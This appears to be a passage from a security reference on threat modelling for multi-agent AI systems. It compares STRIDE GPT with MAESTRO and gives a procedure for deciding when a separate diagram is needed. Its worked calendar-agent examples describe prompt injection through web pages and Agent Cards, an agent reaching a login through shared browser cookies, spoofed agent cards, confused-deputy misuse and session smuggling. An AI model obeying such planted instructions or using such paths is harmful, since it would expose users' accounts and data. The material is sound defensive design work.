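The experiment also wasn't a clean test of STRIDE against MAESTRO. Since version 0.15, STRIDE GPT has had a mode for agentic systems that draws on MAESTRO and can add threats such as agent impersonation, tampering with messages between agents, and compromises that spread. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.18 and kept MAESTRO's terms out of their descriptions, but they don't report which mode they chose. The tool therefore either had some of MAESTRO's ideas built in or ran without the feature most relevant to the comparison. They also don't report giving it a data-flow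 diagram, which version 0.18 can use. The experiment therefore compares two lists of threats and can't show whether a different diagram would have helped.

The scoring favoured MAESTRO too. The researchers used MAESTRO to write the threat catalogue and then measured how much of it STRIDE GPT reproduced, so MAESTRO's coverage was complete by definition. Still, all 124 of STRIDE GPT's rows matched threats already in the catalogue, which is some evidence that the catalogue is broad.

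The 16 misses are less certain than the matches because the researchers checked only the matches by hand. The annotators received the catalogue and AP2's documentation but not STRIDE GPT's output, so they could judge whether a threat was real and distinct, but not whether the second model had overlooked a row in that output that described it.

Even if STRIDE GPT did miss all 16, most of them don't specifically concern sub-agents. Only three threats in the catalogue explicitly involve sub-agents, so at least 13 of the misses must be about something else. The paper groups the misses by the part of AP2 that fails, without naming them:

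| What fails | Threats in the catalogue | Missed by STRIDE GPT |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a mandate | 10 | 4 |
| Proof of who authorised it | 9 | 1 |
| Software, suppliers and the discovery of other agents | 13 | 4 |
| The link between an approval and its transaction | 9 | 3 |
| Records for settling disputes | 7 | 4 |

Some of the 13 may still involve the shopping agent's dealings with the merchant's agent, or tools that both sides share. But STRIDE GPT did worst on records for disputes, where it missed four of seven threats. One threat in that group, a legal duty to delete data that somebody later needs as evidence, could arise with a single agent. STRIDE GPT did best on proof of who authorised a mandate, even though that group includes the gap in proving a sub-agent's authority.

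Researchers could test whether the extra agents make a difference by planting the three sub-agent threats in a test system and describing it twice, once with a single box for each side and once with every sub-agent shown. They would then run the same tool many times on each description and count how often it found each threat.

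## When to draw a separate multi-agent diagram

Nobody has yet run such a test, so developers have to decide without direct evidence whether a separate diagram would help them find more threats. Some security practitioners treat another agent as one more outside party, which an ordinary data-flow diagram can show. Others think any system of several agents needs its own analysis, and some decide case by case.

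### Another agent as one more outside party

A2A's developers built the protocol around this view. The project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* describes remote agents as standard enterprise applications that communicate over HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic. Agents are typically "opaque" to one another, meaning they share no memory, tools or direct access to resources. A company can therefore protect its dealings with them using the encryption, login systems and monitoring it already has for other web services.

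Logins work in the usual way too, according to Red Hat's *How to enhance Agent2Agent security* (2025). Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent and lists the credentials it requires. The calling agent obtains those credentials separately and puts them in the header of every web request. The receiving agent identifies the caller through the connection, not the message text.

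On this view, a modeller whose agent books rooms through a hotel's agent would draw the hotel's agent as an external entity behind a trust boundary, like the government website in the calendar task, and treat everything that crosses the boundary as untrusted. The A2A project's *a2a-samples* includes a warning to treat an outside agent's card, messages, task statuses and results this way. Task statuses matter because control-flow hijacking relies on false error reports.

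Similarly, the security firm Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025) points out that attackers and defenders both know A2A's underlying web technology well, and that developers have long experience building interfaces that treat input as untrusted. Semgrep expects most mistakes to occur in the code that processes tasks and calls the language model.

Shostack (2026) goes further in *PHANTOM-B*, writing that data-flow diagrams "don't even require extension" for language models or MCP servers. PHANTOM-B is a checklist of eight threats for the parts of a system that contain a language model, and modellers use it alongside STRIDE. It includes hallucination and over-reliance on the model, which cover some of the ordinary mistakes that STRIDE has no category for, such as a misread number. A modeller with two agents could apply the checklist to each agent in the same diagram.

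Shostack rates MAESTRO as very hard to learn and hard to use, and he objects that it doesn't follow the four questions. He is comparing it with his own method, though, and he didn't evaluate which threats MAESTRO finds.

His claim about diagrams is also limited to the notation, and he doesn't discuss groups of agents. A multi-agent diagram uses the same boxes, arrows and dashed lines as any other data-flow diagram, so someone could accept his claim and still draw one.

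Treating another agent as an outside party works best when the agents are opaque to each other. It works less well for agents in the same browser, which share logins, and for sub-agents, which may share memory. A sub-agent also works for the same user and may have the user's credentials, so it isn't an outside party.

Even between companies, some of the problems on Semgrep's list go beyond untrusted input. A2A doesn't require an agent to get the user's approval before passing sensitive data to another agent. It also allows access tokens that cover far more than one task, which makes a confused deputy more dangerous. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, an article from Shostack's firm, Dandy argues that the four questions still work for AI but warns that language models have fuzzier boundaries than traditional databases.

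### Several agents as a system of their own

Huang thinks STRIDE is a usable starting point for AI agents but needs significant additions. OWASP wrote a separate guide to multi-agent systems because it believes they add complexity and new places to attack.

The MAESTRO playbook's *Overview* gives more specific reasons. An attacker who can influence message timing can turn a race condition between agents into a security flaw. When several agents contribute to a decision, it is hard to tell which one supplied a particular step and whether that step was legitimate. Each agent may also have its own credentials, so a group of dozens would have dozens of identities to manage.

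The *Overview* adds that the attack surface grows "combinatorially" with the number of components. Suppose any agent in a group can message any other. One agent reads web pages, another has the user's login, and an attacker wants to get text from the first to the second. If the text never passes through the same agent twice, the number of possible routes is:

- 2 in a group of three agents
- 16 in a group of five
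- 109,601 in a group of ten.

Nobody could check every route in the last group, so its developers would have to restrict who can message whom. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends trust zones for this. Agents accept instructions only from authorised coordinators, and the network blocks connections between zones that don't need them. Developers can't plan such zones on a diagram that shows all the agents as one box.

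Christian Schneider divides a system into five zones, including messages between agents, and treats every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary. He considers a diagram without these boundaries just an optimistic component diagram.

Other attacks need a conversation. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes "agent session smuggling", which affects only agents that keep track of earlier messages in an exchange. A modeller who draws another company's agent as one box with one arrow may overlook what that agent could do over twenty messages.

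But "several agents" covers a wide range of designs. A rule that always required a new diagram would create extra work for little benefit when a developer adds a small model that shortens web pages. In the analysis of AP2, adding agents often did not change how the researchers classed a design. Some of Schneider's criticism also applies to single-agent systems, which can have tools and memory that a poor diagram leaves out.

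### Letting the design decide

For the software company SAS, the need for extra analysis depends on what agents can pass to one another. Its *Threat modeling for agentic systems* (2025) recommends that a threat model record each agent's goals and instructions, much as it records data flows and trust boundaries. If two agents can exchange goals, the modeller should plan for one passing a bad goal to the other. This can happen only if the second agent trusts the first, so a developer can check the design for that trust.

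*Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, from the security firm Bishop Fox, treats STRIDE and MAESTRO as complementary. STRIDE works particularly well when components behave predictably and have clear roles, while MAESTRO helps locate threats in an AI system's layers. Bishop Fox illustrates both with a flight-booking system that has only one agent, so it evidently doesn't reserve MAESTRO for multi-agent systems.

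*MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*, a guide from agentic-threat-modeling, the project behind the MAESTRO playbook, still applies all seven layers to systems with one agent. The analyst can skip tampering with messages between agents, collusion, and agents that hold conflicting versions of the same data. However, conflicting data becomes a problem again if the agent handles many requests at once, because two of its runs can change the same record. An analyst who only counted agents would miss this problem, which can be found by checking what the runs share.

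The case-by-case view is more flexible than either alternative, but easier to abuse. Without a definite rule, a developer in a hurry can always decide that the design doesn't need another diagram.

### What published guidance recommends

W3C's draft guide of June 23, 2026 comes closest to a rule for diagrams. It has two tests:

- If the modellers have to explain important behaviour that isn't visible in the diagram, something is probably missing.
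- If they can't follow the diagram from start to finish because it has too much detail, they should split it into a high-level diagram and focused sub-diagrams.

A diagram fails the first test if a developer has to point to the box marked "agent" and explain that, inside it, the reader sends its report to the clerk, and that report matters to security. Under the second test, a sub-diagram only has to cover the part that was hard to follow.

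W3C also recommends that modellers whose diagram has no trust boundaries ask whether everything shown really has the same privileges, access and responsibilities. Modellers can ask the same question about what is inside a single box. However, W3C wrote the guide for web standards and leaves modellers to judge which behaviour is "important".

OWASP instead starts with the individual agent. OWASP's *Agentic Threats Navigator* (2025) summarises its approach, and the full version asks six questions:

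| Question, in short | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent choose its own steps? | Manipulated goals, deceptive behaviour, actions that nobody can trace |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Poisoned memory, false information that builds up |
| Does it use tools or outside services? | Misused tools and privileges, overload, hostile code, abuse of MCP or A2A, compromised suppliers |
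| Does it rely on authentication? | Impersonation of agents, users or services |
| Does it need people to take part? | Overwhelmed reviewers, manipulated users |
| Does the system rely on several interacting agents? | Poisoned messages, rogue agents, people who exploit delegation between agents |

The answer to each of the first five questions is already yes for the single calendar agent. OWASP expects analysts to understand the threats those questions cover before considering how the threats could spread among agents.

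The sixth question doesn't settle whether to draw another diagram, because a yes answer only leads to more threats to consider. It also covers only a system that "relies" on several agents, which leaves out unrelated agents that merely share a browser.

According to the MAESTRO playbook's *Overview*, the method is probably excessive for a simple call to a language model with no tools, memory or autonomy, but useful for anything beyond that, which includes practically every web agent. On the form in agentic-threat-modeling's *Templates*, the analyst records whether the system has one agent or several, and the answer determines which layers and threats get the most attention. Under the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, the analyst documents every channel between agents, including its protocol and trust assumptions.

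NIST plans separate guidance for single-agent and multi-agent systems but hasn't published it yet. It is developing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. As of October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed both overlays as proposed. The project had released only a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. It was renamed after a September executive order that requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Planning two overlays suggests that NIST expects the necessary controls to differ, but developers can't yet use the overlays to decide which kind of system they have.

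### A procedure for deciding

The following procedure is this reference's own synthesis. It combines W3C's tests with the differences that mattered in the attacks and failures described earlier, and nobody has tested it. Developers start with their ordinary diagram. They then answer these questions for each other agent that exchanges messages with theirs or shares anything with it:

1. Does either agent have authority that the other lacks, such as a login, a tool or a spending limit?
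2. Does the other agent act for a different principal?
3. Can either agent change something that the other later uses, such as a cookie, a file or a shopping cart?
4. Does the other agent open a route to data, money or accounts that the first couldn't otherwise reach?
5. If any answer so far is yes, does this create a threat that the present diagram can't show?

To answer the last question, the developers write the threat as one sentence that gives its starting point, each agent it passes through, and the harm at the end. Someone else then tries to trace the sentence on the diagram. What they do next depends on how far that person gets:

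| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The whole path is visible | Keep the diagram and add the threat to the list |
| A label or an arrow is missing | Add it to the present diagram |
| Part of the path is hidden inside a box | Draw a sub-diagram of that path |
| The path depends on what another principal's agent may do | Draw the exchange as a separate flow, with identity, authority and evidence |
| The threat depends on timing or on variation between runs | Use a sequence diagram or repeated tests |

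If the answers to the first four questions are all no, the developers don't need a separate multi-agent diagram. If any answer is yes, they can use the last question to avoid drawing a new diagram for every small helper.

A weakness of this procedure is that developers have to think of a threat before they can discover that the diagram hides it. They can start with OWASP's three multi-agent threats. They can also start with the most valuable login in the system and work backwards to find whose text could influence the agent that uses it.

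Here are the answers for three versions of the calendar task:

| | Helper model | Two agents in one browser | Employer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different authority? | No | Yes, only one should use the login | Yes, it can edit every employee's calendar |
| Different principal? | No | No | Yes, the employer |
| Shared state? | Yes, notes and login | Yes, tabs and cookies | Yes, the record of the task |
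| Route to new assets? | No | Yes, from the page reader to the calendar | Yes, to colleagues' calendars |
| Threat missing from the diagram? | Only a label | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Same diagram | Focused sub-diagram | Separate flow |

### A helper model with the same access

In the simplest version, the government's holiday page is long, so the agent has a cheaper model summarise it. Both models run in the same software, use the same notes and login, and act on the employee's behalf.

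The diagram keeps its original eight elements and its boundaries, with the helper inside the box marked "agent".

The helper adds two threats. Its summary may repeat a planted instruction in ordinary wording that no longer looks suspicious. It may also leave out a holiday or get a date wrong.

The existing diagram shows how the planted instruction could travel from the page to the agent and then to the calendar. A hijacked helper could do no more than a hijacked agent could. The developers therefore only need to label the summaries as untrusted and store each one with the address of its page. They can catch wrong dates by comparing the summary with another official list. A new diagram wouldn't help with either threat.

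Developers need a separate multi-agent diagram if they take the login away from the helper and rely on that as a defence. A diagram that draws the models as one box can't show which model has the login, so nobody could use it to check whether the defence works.

### Two agents in one browser

Suppose the developers use a reader agent for public pages and a clerk agent for the calendar. The reader isn't supposed to use the employee's login. But both agents control the same browser, which has one set of cookies, so the calendar can't distinguish the reader's requests from the clerk's.

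The sub-diagram needs six elements: the government website, the reader, the clerk, the shared browser, its login store and the work calendar. The high-level diagram can keep its single agent box, with a note that points to the sub-diagram.

The modeller draws a boundary between the reader and the clerk, which the reader's report crosses, and keeps the boundary between the browser and the calendar. The modeller should also draw a third boundary, between the reader and the login store, and mark it as missing because the developers intended it but the browser doesn't enforce it.

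| Threat | Path | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A planted sentence gets the clerk to share the calendar | Website → reader → clerk → browser → calendar | Reports with fields only for dates |
| The page gets the reader to open the calendar itself | Website → reader → browser → calendar | A separate browser profile for each agent |
| The reader signs the browser in to an attacker's account, where the clerk then enters data | Website → reader → login store → clerk | Separate profiles, and a check of the account name before typing |
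| Nobody can tell which agent changed the calendar | Reader or clerk → browser → calendar | A record of which agent sent each command |

The sub-diagram is worth drawing because of the path in the second row. That path doesn't go through the clerk, so the developers could inspect every report and still miss the attack. The original diagram would show the same event as the agent opening the calendar, which it is supposed to do.

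Giving the agents separate profiles removes the reader's route to the login and leaves the report as the main link between them. The developers can then simplify the sub-diagram by deleting the boundary that no longer exists.

If the agents come from different companies, each developer can still draw "another agent in this browser" as a process connected to the same login store, and list what that agent could do with that access.

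### The employer's agent at the other end

In the last version, the employer no longer lets employees' agents log in to the calendar. The employee's agent has to ask the employer's personnel agent to add the holidays. The personnel agent accepts requests through A2A and can edit every employee's calendar.

The separate flow includes the employee, the employee's agent, the personnel agent and its Agent Card, the employer's login page, the calendar, and a log on each side. One boundary surrounds the employee's agent and its log, and another surrounds the employer's systems. The modeller also needs a boundary between the personnel agent and the calendar, because the agent's access is much wider than this task requires.

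With the features of A2A's current version, which Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains for developers, the exchange could go like this:

1. The employee's agent fetches the personnel agent's card and checks its signature.
2. It sends the holiday dates, and the personnel agent opens a task with its own identifier.
3. The personnel agent needs the employee's approval, so it changes the task's status to "authorisation required".
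4. The employee's agent passes the request to the employee, who approves the dates on the employer's login page.
5. The personnel agent enters the dates and reports that the task is complete.
6. Each side saves its record of the exchange.

The modeller can then look for threats to identity, authority and evidence.

An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, so that every request goes to the attacker's agent. If the original card is signed, the employee's agent can detect the change. But as Ghumare explains, a valid signature doesn't show that the organisation behind it deserves trust, and the attacker could sign a card too. The employee's agent therefore needs to be told in advance which key belongs to the employer. It also has to treat the card's text as untrusted, since a description or example could contain a prompt injection. Semgrep found that A2A supported signed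 cards but didn't require them.

When agents interact, it is easier to mistake what has been authorised. A task's change to "authorisation required" doesn't authorise anything, and the personnel agent mustn't assume that an approval for one request covers later messages in the same task. The employee should send any credential directly to the employer, because every agent that passes it along can read it. The personnel agent could also become a confused deputy, using its own access to edit a colleague's calendar without permission. Semgrep recommends capability-based access, in which permission applies to one particular resource. The employee's approval could give the personnel agent a token that only lets it add entries to that employee's calendar.

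If the employer later questions a day off, someone has to compare the dates the employee approved with those in the message and the calendar. Ghumare recommends using the task identifier to connect the records, but warns that developers usually set up logging separately for each layer. If the personnel agent reaches the calendar through MCP, its records of the task and of the calendar edit may not be linked automatically. A signed receipt from the employer's side, showing the final dates, would give the employee's side additional evidence.

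The flow also shows threats outside these three areas. The personnel agent might ask a series of reasonable questions whose answers together reveal why the employee wants time off. It could also reveal that another person's task exists by replying "access denied" to one guessed identifier and "not found" to another. A2A also allows an agent to send the same notification twice. If the employee's agent starts the next step after each notification, it could make the same request twice.

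The personnel agent wouldn't need a separate multi-agent diagram if it only published a list of company holidays. The employee's agent could treat the list like any other untrusted page, and it would be enough to show the personnel agent as an external entity in the ordinary diagram. Much of the extra modeling work comes from letting the personnel agent act on the employee's request.

### What the extra diagram costs

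In a group of *n* agents, each can send messages to *n* − 1 others. If the modeller counts each direction separately, the number of channels is:

*n* × (*n* − 1)

Three agents have 6 channels and five have 20. Checking each channel against the six STRIDE types means answering 36 questions for three agents and 120 for five. At two minutes per question, that takes just over an hour for three agents and four hours for five.

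An orchestrator can reduce the number of channels among five agents from 20 to 8 if the other four communicate only with it. But if all five can also read and change the same memory store, each agent can still influence the other four, which restores all 20 paths of influence. The store adds only ten arrows to the diagram, five for reading and five for writing. Counting only direct messages would miss these paths and underestimate the modelling work.

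Like the work on channels, identifying possible attackers takes longer in a full multi-agent analysis. The agentic-threat-modeling project estimates one to two hours, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for a single agent. Developers also have to update the diagram whenever they add an agent or change its access. Otherwise, someone may rely on a boundary that no longer exists.

These drawbacks are a reason to keep sub-diagrams small. The reader and the clerk need one even if their product has ten other agents, but it only has to include those that can affect the same path.

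### Recording a decision not to draw one

If the developers keep the ordinary diagram, they should record why. W3C asks modellers to document what they leave out of scope and to make their assumptions explicit. It also recommends asking what threat would appear if an assumption turned out to be false. For the helper model, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep the helper inside the agent's box |
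| Reason | It has the same principal and access as the agent, and the present diagram shows the path from the page to the calendar |
| First assumption | The software labels every summary as untrusted |
| Threat if false | The agent treats a planted sentence as the employee's request |
| Second assumption | Only one helper runs at a time |
| Threat if false | Two helpers overwrite each other's notes, and the agent misses a holiday |
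| Remaining threat | The helper misreads a date that also passes the comparison with the second list |
| Responsible person | The developer who maintains the agent's permissions |
| Next review | The next release, or earlier if a trigger occurs |

The record should also say what would reopen the decision. For the helper, the triggers could be:

- The helper gains or loses a login, a tool or access to a data store.
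- It starts to work for another user or another company's agent.
- Its summaries remain in memory after the task ends.
- The software starts to run several helpers at once.
- The agent can find and use new agents while it is running.
- A test or an incident reveals a path that isn't in the diagram.

A new language model or prompt may not change the diagram, but developers should still repeat their tests. In the AP2 camera attack, a changed prompt disabled the consent sub-agent's check without altering any box or arrow in the diagram.

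Software can check for some of these triggers. Before each release, it could compare the list of agents and their permissions with the record and, if they differ, block the release until someone reviews the decision. This won't work for outside agents that the system discovers later, since they aren't on any list. For those, the record can include limits instead, such as allowing unknown agents to supply information but never to receive a login, and require a new review of the decision when a developer wants to relax them.
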